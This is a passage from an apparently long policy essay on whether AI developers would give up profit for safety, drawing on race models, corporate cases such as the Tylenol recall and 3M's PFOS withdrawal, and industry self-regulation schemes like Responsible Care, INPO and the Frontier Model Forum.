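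The model leaves out courts, insurers, customers and everyone else outside the race. Teams choose their safety level once and cannot make agreements. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every team equally. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that customers discover a team's carelessness and refuse to use its product.

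Later models differ on whether companies would slow down if the danger were great enough. In *Strategic Preemption*, players race however large the catastrophe is, because it would hurt them all just as much whether they moved first or second. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a more hopeful result for two companies that can change speed at any time. Racing is an equilibrium when the danger is low, but slowing down is the only equilibrium when it is high. In between, either can happen, so a company's choice may depend on what it expects the other to do.

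*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up AI development in an illustrative scenario with three companies. When the companies race, they take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Under the shared rule that would be best for them, they take 69 months. A racing company would accept another month of delay only if the delay removed 33 times as much danger as the three would require if they decided together. Most of that difference comes from the contest for commercial leadership. But Gan assumed how fast the companies were racing and then set the strength of the contest to match, so the numbers illustrate the argument rather than measure the real industry.

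### Can a careful leader raise standards?

Anthropic's leaders have answered this kind of pessimism with the idea of a "race to the top", in which a careful company at the front of the field leads its rivals to adopt its standards. The leader can publish its safety methods, which makes them cheaper for others to adopt. Business customers may start to demand the same tests from every supplier, and researchers may prefer to work for the more careful company. Legislators can also require a practice more easily once a successful company has shown that it is affordable. If rivals follow, they no longer fill the gap when the leader waits, and society recovers most of its $500 million gain.

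The race model partly supports the idea that it matters who is in front, since a team with a long lead can be careful and still stay ahead. It also shows why that care might not last, because the leader becomes less careful as its lead shrinks. Gan finds that when one company slows down slightly, its rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on the prize. With three companies, the rivals slow down only if commercial leadership is worth more than three times what each company would have without it. Even when a larger sacrifice makes rivals slow down, they match only part of it.

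People may also take more risks when they are behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who fell behind in a simplified race made more unsafe choices. The race was short and the finding came from exploratory analysis, so it is only suggestive. But if companies behave the same way, a leader that pulls ahead to set an example could make its rivals more reckless.

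For the race-to-the-top argument to be right, rivals would have to copy the leader's rules that reduce profit, such as holding back a finished model, and not just publish a similar document. They would also have to do so because of the leader's example rather than a new law or government threat. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is limited evidence on how well these work over the long term. The hardest test comes when a less careful rival catches up. The argument has strong support if the leader then keeps its rule and the rival adopts it, but if the leader relaxes the rule because its rivals never followed, competition has lowered the leader's standards to theirs.

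## Which companies in other industries gave up profit for safety?

If the economics is right, companies give up profit for safety mainly when they expect to earn it back or when somebody can make them pay for the harm. Admirers of corporate responsibility often cite five decisions as exceptions. Johnson & Johnson recalled Tylenol in 1982, Volvo began sharing its seat belt design in 1959, and DuPont promised in 1988 to stop making chemicals that damage the ozone layer. 3M withdrew a stain-proofing chemical in 2000, and the pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling tobacco in 2014. These famous cases show what such decisions cost and who makes them, but not how often companies make them.

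### Johnson & Johnson and Tylenol

Between September 29 and October 1, 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Extra-Strength Tylenol capsules that someone had laced with cyanide. McNeil, a subsidiary of the health-care company Johnson & Johnson, made Tylenol. Moore (1982) reported in *The fight to save Tylenol* that the drug had 35% of the American painkiller market and earned 15% to 20% of Johnson & Johnson's profits.

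By October 1 the company knew that the poisoned capsules came from two different factories, so someone had almost certainly poisoned them in Chicago. James Burke, Johnson & Johnson's chairman, nevertheless began arguing for a recall of all Extra-Strength capsules. On October 4 he went to Washington, where the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised him not to rush. The FBI thought a recall would show the poisoner that he could bring down a large company, and the FDA feared it would cause more anxiety than it relieved. The next day, after an apparent copycat poisoning in California, the FDA agreed that Burke had to recall all Tylenol capsules. The recall covered 31 million bottles with a retail value of more than $100 million.

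So the government at first held the company back. McNeil's managers also had doubts, and Burke told Moore it was hard to convince them that "we didn't care what it cost to fix the problem." Burke overruled people, but he was the company's most senior manager, and no safety board was involved.

The recall cost about $100 million before tax, and quarterly earnings fell to 51 cents a share from 78 cents a year earlier. Sales of Tylenol products initially dropped by 80%. American Home Products, which sold a rival painkiller with the same active ingredient, began running its factories around the clock.

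Much of that loss would have come without a recall. In the company's surveys, 94% of consumers had heard about the poisonings. Most Tylenol users didn't blame the company, but 61% said they were unlikely to buy the capsules again, and half said the same of the tablets. Johnson & Johnson was taking back bottles that many of its customers no longer wanted. Its executives also planned to relaunch the brand and thought it would lead the market even if only half its customers returned. Some outside analysts were more pessimistic, so the recovery was uncertain.

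Recalling Tylenol was a gamble for Johnson & Johnson, but the product came back in tamper-resistant packaging and soon had a bigger market share than before. In *McNeilab, Inc. v. North River Ins. Co*, the federal judge Barry (1986) called the campaign "a major business coup" while ruling on the company's attempt to make insurers pay for it. Johnson & Johnson had earlier decided that recall insurance was too expensive, but after the recall it sued nine of its insurers, arguing that the recall had spared them from further lawsuits. Barry rejected the claim, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld her decision in *Appeal of McNeilab, Inc* (1987), so the company had to bear the cost itself.

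### Volvo's seat belt

Nils Bohlin, a Volvo engineer, designed a seat belt that held the chest and hips and that a driver could fasten with one hand. Volvo made it standard in the front seats of its cars in Scandinavia in 1959. According to Volvo Cars, the company immediately let every other carmaker use the patent. Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* dates that decision to around 1963, and Bohlin's own history of the belt, *Refinements of Restraint System Design* (Bohlin, 1981), doesn't mention the decision.

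At first the patent may not have been worth much. Another three-point belt already existed, and the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention* says the office's examiners were unsure whether Bohlin's was new. Few carmakers wanted belts, so royalties would probably have been small. In the 1950s Vattenfall, Sweden's state power company, had asked its car suppliers for belts because its employees were having so many road accidents. The suppliers replied that belts would frighten motorists by making driving seem dangerous.

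That changed when governments began to require belts. The United States required them in new cars from the 1968 model year, and Germany from 1974. An American patent granted in 1962 would normally have lasted until 1979, so Volvo may have given up a good deal of money, although nobody could have known that in 1959.

Gunnar Engellau, Volvo's president, led the push for seat belts. A relative of his had died in a road accident partly because of flaws in an older belt design, and a surgeon who advised Vattenfall had urged him to fit belts in Volvo's cars. The Swedish state also helped, through Vattenfall, though the usual account leaves this out. When the carmakers turned Vattenfall down, two of its engineers designed a diagonal belt, and Bohlin credited their work as the basis for what followed. Swedish regulators set standards for belts in 1958 but did not require them in front seats until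 the 1969 models, ten years after Volvo had made its belt standard equipment.

Of the five cases, this one best supports the idea of a race to the top. Bohlin wrote that Volvo's decision put pressure on competitors, and that Swedish law later matched what Volvo had already done. But the belt also improved Volvo's own cars and helped build its reputation for safety. Sharing a safety feature is much easier than withholding a product, because the company that shares it still has just as much to sell.

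### DuPont's pledge on CFCs

DuPont's case is the closest to an AI developer's written safety policy, because the company said in advance what would make it stop. It was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam packaging. In the 1970s scientists warned that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if their use threatened health, but DuPont itself would decide whether the evidence was good enough.

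For thirteen years DuPont judged that the evidence did not meet the condition of its pledge. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve CFC production by the end of the century. The following February, three American senators asked DuPont to honor its pledge. DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on March 4 that the company stood by the pledge but that the science "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions," according to the Greenpeace case study *Du Pont*. Later that month a panel of scientists assembled by NASA reported that the ozone layer over the Northern Hemisphere had already thinned by 1.7% to 3%. Three weeks after Heckert's refusal, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*.

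The timing suggests that the science mattered, since the business case can hardly have changed much in three weeks. But by then DuPont also had good commercial reasons to stop making CFCs. Dialogue Earth notes that the company had identified a leading substitute in 1976, patented a way to make it in 1980, and applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the treaty. In 1988 the head of its CFC division spoke of "a billion-pound market out there." Maxwell and Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that international regulation gave DuPont a chance to sell something better. They also point to the threat of American regulation. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reports that Congress was considering a bill to go further than the treaty when DuPont made its announcement.

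If DuPont alone had stopped making CFCs in 1975, its customers could have bought them from its rivals. A treaty that restricted everyone removed much of that risk and turned DuPont's lead in substitutes into an advantage. Even then, DuPont gave no timetable for stopping. Company officials expected substitutes for the main uses to take at least five years, and Smith (1998) records that DuPont went on making CFCs between 1988 and 1995 while it tried to introduce the substitutes.

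The pledge had some effect, because the senators could hold DuPont to it. But a promise to stop once danger is proven depends on who judges the proof, and at DuPont that person also ran the business.

### 3M and PFOS

On May 16, 2000, 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS, a chemical that repelled oil and water in Scotchgard fabric protector, food packaging and fire-fighting foam. Higgins (2003), in *3M and the Withdrawal of PFOS*, put the affected sales at $320 million a year, about 2% of the company's total.

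Higgins argued that 3M had little to fear from regulators. To ban a chemical already on the market, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to show that it posed an unreasonable risk, and also to consider its benefits, the available substitutes and the economic effects. The EPA had spent nearly ten years on a rule banning asbestos and compiled a 45,000-page record, but a court still struck down the ban. The agency had much less evidence on PFOS. Higgins concluded that 3M had acted mainly out of environmental responsibility, and perhaps to a small extent out of worry about future lawsuits.

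3M gets less credit in the EPA's account. On the day of the announcement, Charles Auer, who ran the agency's chemical control division, emailed officials abroad that 3M had acted "following negotiations with EPA" (*Phaseout of PFOS*, Auer, 2000). PFOS stayed in the human body for years, and in one study all the offspring of rats given higher doses had died. Auer admitted that regulation would have been "difficult and time consuming at best," but also wrote that the world should stop making and using the chemical. Two days later the agency said publicly that it had pressed 3M to find a solution (*EPA says it pressured 3M over Scotchgard chemical*, Barboza, 2000).

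Both accounts can be true. The EPA could not easily ban PFOS, but it could tell the public what it knew. Higgins thought a legal battle might have been disastrous for 3M's image even if the company had won, because customers would have learned that a chemical in their carpets and microwave popcorn bags was toxic to rats. The longer 3M kept selling PFOS, the more would have built up in people and the easier it would have become to sue the company.

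Higgins also relied on 3M's record of openness, which now looks much worse. According to ProPublica, a handful of 3M scientists and lawyers learned in the 1970s that PFOS was in the blood of people around the country, and company experiments at the time showed it was toxic. Longreads' *How 3M executives convinced a scientist the forever chemicals she found* (2024), an extract from the same investigation, cites a 1979 internal report that called the chemical "certainly more toxic than anticipated." That year executives consulted an outside toxicologist but told him only part of what they knew. In the late 1990s Kris Hansen, a 3M chemist, found PFOS in samples from dozens of blood banks, and her bosses halted her work. According to Minnesota Public Radio (2005), another scientist, Rich Purdy, resigned three months before the announcement, partly because 3M had not reported all its findings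 to the EPA.

3M later paid a $1.5 million penalty, less than two days' sales of the products it had withdrawn, for 244 violations of the chemicals law. Several involved failing to report on PFOS and related compounds. 3M neither admitted nor denied the violations.

The withdrawal lasted. 3M ended production worldwide by the end of 2002 and reformulated Scotchgard. It had been the only American manufacturer of PFOS, so no domestic rival was ready to take over its customers, and the EPA then restricted new uses. 3M still faced claims over its earlier sales, and in 2023 it agreed to pay American water suppliers at least $10.3 billion over contamination with PFOS and similar chemicals. That is more than 30 times the $320 million in annual sales it gave up, so 3M would probably have been better off stopping in 1979.

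### CVS and tobacco

CVS faced the least government pressure of the five companies. In February 2014 it announced that it would stop selling tobacco in all its stores, and it stopped that September. It expected to lose about $2 billion in revenue a year, less than 2% of its total. A few cities, including San Francisco and Boston, had banned tobacco sales in pharmacies, but no national ban was expected. Its main rivals, Walgreens and Rite Aid, kept selling cigarettes, and its customers could buy them there instead, so the direct benefit to health was probably smaller than one would expect from the lost sales.

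Larry Merlo, the chief executive of CVS, said that selling cigarettes was inconsistent with the company's purpose of improving health. CVS also had a business reason to stop. It earned most of its money from prescriptions and from managing drug benefits for employers and insurers, and it wanted those employers and insurers to see it as a health-care company. It changed its name to CVS Health when it stopped selling cigarettes. Total revenue rose that year because other parts of the business were growing, so it is hard to tell whether the decision paid for itself. CVS has not gone back to selling tobacco.

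### Character or circumstances?

Johnson & Johnson's record on baby powder suggests that its Tylenol recall did not happen simply because it was more conscientious than other companies. Its Credo, written in 1943, puts patients and customers first and stockholders last. Admirers often credit the Credo for the recall, but it also applied to the company's baby powder. In 1973 the press reported that asbestos had contaminated some of the powder. The company still resented the story in 1982, when Moore described it as misleading. In 2018 Reuters reported, from internal documents, that the company's talc had sometimes tested positive for small amounts of asbestos between 1971 and the early 2000s, and that the company had not told regulators. Johnson & Johnson denies that its talc contained asbestos or caused cancer. In 2020, after thousands of lawsuits, it stopped selling talc-based baby powder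 in the United States and Canada and blamed falling demand.

DuPont's conduct over PFOA, a chemical related to PFOS that it used to make Teflon, was also very different from its announcement on CFCs. When 3M decided to stop making PFOA as well as PFOS, DuPont began looking for a new supplier, according to Mother Jones' *Coming Clean* (2001). The EPA later accused DuPont of withholding evidence of PFOA's dangers and sought a penalty in the millions of dollars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Says DuPont Withheld Chemical's Danger*. In 2022, CVS agreed to pay about $5 billion to settle claims over its sales of opioid painkillers, without admitting wrongdoing.

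The cases differed in how much outsiders could see. The Tylenol deaths were on the news within hours, and the company could blame a criminal. University and government scientists studied the ozone layer and published their results. The dangers of talc, PFOS and PFOA were slower and more disputed. Much of the evidence was in the companies' own files, and disclosing it would have invited lawsuits over products they had sold for years. 3M changed course after its data had reached the EPA.

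Executives' character still mattered. A different chairman might have taken the FBI's advice in 1982, and many carmakers heard the case for seat belts before Engellau acted on it. But Johnson & Johnson and DuPont each acted differently in different cases, which suggests that circumstances mattered more. AI developers hold most of the test results on their own models, so their position is closer to 3M's in 1979 than to Johnson & Johnson's in 1982.

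### Who made the decisions?

Senior executives led or announced all five decisions. Burke pushed for the Tylenol recall, Engellau backed the seat belt, Heckert reversed DuPont's position, 3M's executives announced the withdrawal of PFOS, and Merlo led CVS to stop selling tobacco. There is no evidence that a safety board overruled management in any of these cases. At 3M, Hansen and Purdy came closest to playing that role, but neither had the power to stop anything.

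The companies also gave up little relative to their size. The Tylenol recall cost Johnson & Johnson just under 2% of a year's sales, and 3M and CVS gave up similar shares of their annual revenue. A diversified company can absorb a loss of that size, but an AI developer that withholds its main model has far fewer other products to sell.

A less famous case from the drug industry comes closer to an override. Companies running large drug trials often appoint a data monitoring committee of independent doctors and statisticians, who can see each group's results while the company's managers cannot. Pfizer had spent about $800 million on torcetrapib, a heart drug, when the trial's committee found in December 2006 that 82 patients taking it had died, compared with 51 in a similar-sized group not taking it. The committee recommended stopping the trial. Pfizer did so at once and abandoned the drug,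 which its executives had been promoting to investors days earlier.

The committee could only make recommendations, but it had information that management lacked, and Pfizer could hardly continue once it knew about the deaths. This made the committee much stronger than an advisory panel that sees only what executives choose to show it. The committee ended a project that management wanted, but the law had already made dangerous drugs almost worthless to drug companies. Pfizer could not have sold torcetrapib without the FDA's approval, and the FDA would not have approved a heart drug that raised the death rate.

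## Have industries policed themselves on safety?

A company that restrains itself alone can lose customers to rivals that don't. A joint scheme is meant to prevent this by holding every company to the same rules. But each member would still do best by breaking the rules while the others followed them, so a lot depends on who can join, whether anyone inspects the members, what happens to those that fail, and who sees the results. The American chemical and nuclear industries each set up a scheme after a famous accident, and the two schemes differed greatly on these points.

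### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The disaster hurt the whole chemical industry, because most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade group, created a program called Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it.

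The program had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets for pollution. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, note that a company could have met the requirement for continued waste reduction by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive, which no outsider had to check. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors may punish one another for breaking a joint agreement.

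King and Lenox tested the program using the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories report their emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 by 1996, leaving many non-members for comparison. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

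The companies that joined polluted more than similar companies that stayed out, and they then reduced their pollution more slowly. Across the industry, emissions weighted by toxicity fell by nearly half during the study. After 1990, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by less than 2 points among members.

King and Lenox were cautious about concluding that the program did harm. When they compared each company's relative performance as a member only with its own performance before joining or after leaving, companies still did worse as members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left during those years, so this test had little data to draw on. Members may also have reported their emissions more thoroughly at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The study is better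 evidence that Responsible Care failed to improve members' performance than that it made their performance worse.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. Companies choose whether to join the program, which can distort the results. If companies that struggle to reduce pollution are keener to join, for example, the program will look worse than it is. To deal with this, they looked for influences on a company's decision to join that would not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. Suppose local politicians force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Meeting the program's codes then costs Dow less, so it is more likely to join, but nothing has directly changed at its plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant's pollution changes when such pressures bring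 its owner into the program, the program is probably the cause. The method fails if cleaning up one plant makes it much cheaper to clean up the others.

They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the program. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase equaled roughly four years of that decline. The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used 2,735 plants and measured pollution per employee. It also found no reduction from membership, but it found an increase, of 7% to 9%, in only some of the calculations.

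Free riding explains why members would do no better than other companies. Suppose 100 chemical companies share a reputation, and one of them could spend $10 million on cleaner equipment. The equipment would improve the industry's reputation and earn the 100 companies $20 million in total, but the company that paid for it would receive only $200,000. If nobody inspects its plant, it can keep the $10 million and still call itself a member.

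King and Lenox argue that members might do worse because membership worked like insurance. After an accident, a member could show a court or a journalist that it had followed the industry's accepted practice. Outsiders found it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones, so the careless ones came under less pressure. Dirty companies had the most to gain from this protection, which would explain why they joined. Non-members lacked it and may have attracted more attention once the program began.

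The program may have done better at preventing accidents than at reducing emissions. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that Responsible Care reduced serious accidents at chemical plants. One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion stops production and makes the news, while slow progress on emissions shows up only in a database. If so, members improved most where failure would have lost them money anyway.

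The association eventually accepted that gentle persuasion was not enough. From 2005 it required every member to be certified by an independent third party, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King later wrote for Tuck School of Business that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had played a direct role in improving the program. They could do that research only because a law required factories to disclose their emissions.

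### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Electricity can be generated in other ways, so another accident might have led the government to close every nuclear plant in the country. Walter McCarthy, who ran the utility Detroit Edison, told his fellow chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

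Every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO. Its inspectors visit each site about every two years, and an inspection lasts five or six weeks, according to Oil & Gas Journal. The teams include staff from other utilities, who know how a plant works and where its managers might hide problems. INPO briefs the owner's chief executive in person, with the company's managers present.

At an annual meeting, INPO's president also showed the chief executives one another's grades. One of them described this to Joseph Rees, who wrote the main history of the institute. The president showed the best-rated utilities first and praised them, then worked down to those rated four or five, whose problems the group discussed frankly. The chief executive called this "management by embarrassment." Rees's book, *Hostages of Each Other*, calls the resulting self-regulation a surprising success. He based it on well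 over a hundred interviews, many with people who seldom spoke publicly. His account depends a good deal on how the industry saw itself.

The grades from INPO's inspections also affect how much a utility pays for insurance and how much cover it can get, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

INPO keeps its findings from the public. At first it sent its reports to every utility, but Rees noticed that the inspectors were writing them very tactfully, because the chief executives worried about who might read them. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes James Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, as saying that this led to more candid discussions. The secrecy also means that the public has to trust INPO. The Los Angeles Times article *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear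 Plants* reports that a group founded by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader compared leaked INPO findings with those of the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and accused the NRC of abandoning tough regulation. The NRC replied that INPO's lists were longer because it also inspected things unrelated to public safety.

INPO's founders considered a board of directors from outside the industry, but chose utility executives because they thought utilities wouldn't respect outsiders. So INPO is a safety board controlled by the companies it judges, and its hardest test was whether it could make a member change when that member refused to listen.

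### Who closed Peach Bottom?

That member was Philadelphia Electric, which owned the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had found out-of-date drawings and procedures there in 1980. In December 1985 its inspectors reported that the plant was getting worse and listed 431 shortcomings. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's chairman that standards were "unacceptably low" and that nothing would change until the chairman personally admitted the need for it, but little changed after the letter.

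The NRC was slower to reach a clear view. In June 1986 it described Peach Bottom's operators as well qualified and their attitude to safety as positive, but a month later it told Congress that the plant was among the ten most hazardous in the country. It ordered the plant to shut down on March 31, 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping and playing video games on duty.

Philadelphia Electric still resisted. When INPO returned that October, it found that 22 of the 23 drawings it checked in one control room were out of date. In January 1988 Pate wrote that the company's reorganization plan kept the same ineffective managers in the most important jobs. An industry panel that INPO had formed was just as critical. The company's president resigned in February and its chairman retired in April. The new managers carried out INPO's reforms, and the NRC let the plant restart in April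 1989. The company put the cost of the shutdown at about $300 million.

Taylor and Wolak, drawing on Rees, treat the case as an example of INPO enforcing its recommendations against serious resistance. It was an override in one sense, since an industry body helped force out managers who had ignored it. But INPO had warned the company for more than a year before the shutdown, with little effect. The managers were forced out only after the government had closed the plant and the company was losing millions of dollars a month. INPO knew more about the plant than the NRC did, and its judgment made it hard for Philadelphia Electric's directors to keep defending their executives, but the NRC had the power to stop the reactor.

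*Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, confirms that INPO had no legal authority over the utilities. The NRC could read INPO's evaluations, but GAO found no evidence that it used them in place of its own inspections. King and Lenox add that INPO twice chose to show its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which then inspected the plant itself and in one case ordered a shutdown. A utility that ignored INPO therefore risked regulatory action as well as embarrassment. In a later presentation on INPO's record, Ellis himself called self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient."

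### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American nuclear plants became safer and more reliable. The risk of an unplanned outage fell faster after Three Mile Island than before it, and fell most at the plants that had been the worst. The average plant ran at less than half its capacity in the early 1970s and at about 91% in 2010. INPO's index of safety and performance nearly doubled between 1995 and 2004.

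Nobody can say how much of this INPO caused. Researchers could compare members of Responsible Care with non-members, but every utility joined INPO at about the same time. The NRC also changed its methods after the accident, a few experienced companies bought many of the plants, and some states began to pay utilities more for running their reactors reliably. The evidence that INPO worked is weaker in that respect than the evidence that Responsible Care did not, although the explanation of how INPO worked is more convincing.

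INPO's members also had to give up less profit for safety than one might expect. A reactor that rarely breaks down is both safer and more profitable. For much of the period, state regulators set electricity prices that let utilities recover reasonable safety costs, and utilities did not lose customers to rivals when they shut a reactor for repairs.

Taylor and Wolak warned that this was changing as more plants sold their power in open markets. Running a reactor cost about $15 per megawatt-hour, while the price of power in Texas reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour in the summer of 2011. An owner with doubts about a reactor's safety would have had a strong reason to keep it running while prices were that high. AI developers constantly face a similar temptation, because a delay costs them most when demand for a new model is highest.

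### When is self-regulation more than symbolic?

An effective scheme may need a regulator behind it, but *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) found that companies do not simply behave better when the regulator threatens them. The study covered American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, and examined which of those that had promised to police themselves later complied better with the law.

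Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of penalties. Short and Toffel explain this by arguing that some managers want to obey the law for its own sake. Close inspection reassures these managers that their competitors have to obey it too, while a direct threat turns the promise into a way of escaping punishment. But plants also differ in ways that are hard to measure, and those that volunteered without a threat may have been more conscientious from the start.

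Plants with a poor record were significantly less likely to follow through. Self-regulation therefore worked least well at the companies that most needed to change, which fits Philadelphia Electric's behavior. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could usefully add to traditional enforcement but not replace it.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists have stopped work on a dangerous technology before any law required it. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that they might give a common gut bacterium a gene that caused cancer or made it resistant to antibiotics. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments until they understood the hazards better. The signatories included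 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped invent the technique and had much to gain from continuing.

Scientists appear to have respected the pause. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed to replace it with precautions that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. They still ruled out a few experiments, but most of the work resumed after a pause of about seven months.

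The government was involved almost from the beginning. Berg's letter asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of America's biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines. The committee first met the day after Asilomar ended, and the NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, less than two years after the letter. A laboratory that broke them could lose its grants. No such rule existed during the pause, but a scientist who ignored the pause would have angered the colleagues who reviewed grant applications and journal articles.

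The people who paused their research in the Asilomar episode, which is often suggested as a model for AI, were academics. They risked losing a discovery to a rival, but few had investors or customers waiting. Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first big company built on recombinant DNA, in April 1976, after the pause was over. Competition soon made the rules harder to follow. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the gene for insulin, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified for such use. They said they destroyed the results and started again.

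### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order offer a better commercial comparison. Customers send them a genetic sequence, and they make it and mail it. Someone could order parts of a deadly virus this way. In 2009 several leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to check orders against a database of dangerous sequences and to verify who their customers are. The members say they account for about 80% of the world's capacity to make genes.

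Screening costs members money and occasionally loses them a sale, and it doesn't benefit the great majority of customers, who are harmless. A company outside the consortium can skip it and charge less. The consortium can turn away or expel a company that doesn't screen, but cannot stop it from selling DNA. A terrorist needs only one seller, so even if members screened 80% of orders perfectly, somebody they refused could still try the companies that fill the other 20%.

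Members' screening isn't perfect either. In 2023 Kevin Esvelt's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped the DNA. Companies have been quicker to fix weaknesses they can repair together at low cost. After Microsoft researchers found that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software missed them, the software's makers issued updates that caught most of the redesigned sequences.

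For years the American government only advised companies to screen their orders. In 2024 the White House issued a rule that would have required federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that did so. The rule would have put pressure on suppliers through their customers, much as the NIH had used its grants. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. At the start of 2026 the United States still had no general law requiring companies to screen. The European Commission had proposed one for Europe the month before, and a Senate bill would create one for America. The consortium has kept voluntary screening going for more than fifteen years but has not been able to make it universal.

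### The Frontier Model Forum

AI developers also have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Membership is open to companies that build the most capable models and can show a commitment to safety. The founders announced the forum within days of making safety pledges to the White House, so they were acting under some political pressure.

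The Forum publishes reports on subjects such as how to test models for dangerous knowledge of biology, and it has helped raise more than $10 million for safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, worrying capabilities and weaknesses in their models. This could prevent accidents, since a company that learns how a rival's safeguards failed can check its own. INPO and Responsible Care also spread good practice in this way.

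The Forum differs from INPO in most other ways. It was not set up to send inspectors into a member's offices to test an unreleased model, and it has no published system for grading its members or telling their chief executives which company ranked last. It cannot fine a company or order it to delay a launch. It could presumably exclude a member, but that company could go on selling its models. Representatives of the member companies run the Forum. INPO has the same weakness, but its executives had agreed to let inspectors into their plants.

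AI developers have some of the conditions that helped INPO. There are only a few leading companies, and a disaster at one could bring strict laws on the rest. But they compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. *Oil & Gas Journal* raised similar difficulties when a presidential commission suggested an INPO for offshore drilling in 2011. It noted that drilling companies had trade secrets to protect, and that antitrust law made it riskier for their executives to act together than for executives of regulated utilities. An AI scheme could avoid some of these problems by having independent inspectors see each company's test results and share only the grades.

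The members would still need a reason to accept a bad grade. A nuclear utility that quarreled with INPO had to worry about its insurance and about the NRC, the federal agency that could close its reactors. An AI developer could leave the Forum over a bad grade, and no American agency licenses AI models as the NRC licenses reactors.

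## How have company ethics boards and mission guardians fared?

An AI developer can leave an industry scheme, so some people put more hope in a company's own safety board. Technology companies have been promising such boards since at least 2014. Most of the boards could only advise, and companies have closed or bypassed several of them. A few companies have given mission guardians power over investors, but the results are hard to interpret.

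### What a board needs in order to stop a product

To stop a product that management wants to sell, a board needs early information, a veto, staff, money, members whom management can't remove, and protection from being abolished. Schuett and colleagues discuss each of these, but they treat most as options and think the right mix varies by company.

A company has to choose the board's first members, but management has a harder time steering a board that fills its own vacancies. Schuett and colleagues would allow a member to be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, and never for a decision the member made.

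Information is harder to secure. An outside board depends largely on what the company chooses to tell it, and managers can withhold facts, send them late or bury them in long documents. A board that receives 400 pages of test results on the Friday before a Monday launch has little chance to object, even though the company has consulted it. The board also needs the right to call its own meetings so that it can respond to an emergency that management would like to ignore.

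A contract can make an outside board's decisions binding, but a company can still break the contract and pay damages. Schuett and colleagues think it is very difficult, if not impossible, to give an internal committee of employees a legally binding veto. In 2023 the only ethics board they knew of with binding powers was Meta's Oversight Board, which can reverse the company's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. The board had a budget of $20 million a year, which Meta paid several years ahead through a trust so that it couldn't cut off the board's funding after an unwelcome ruling.

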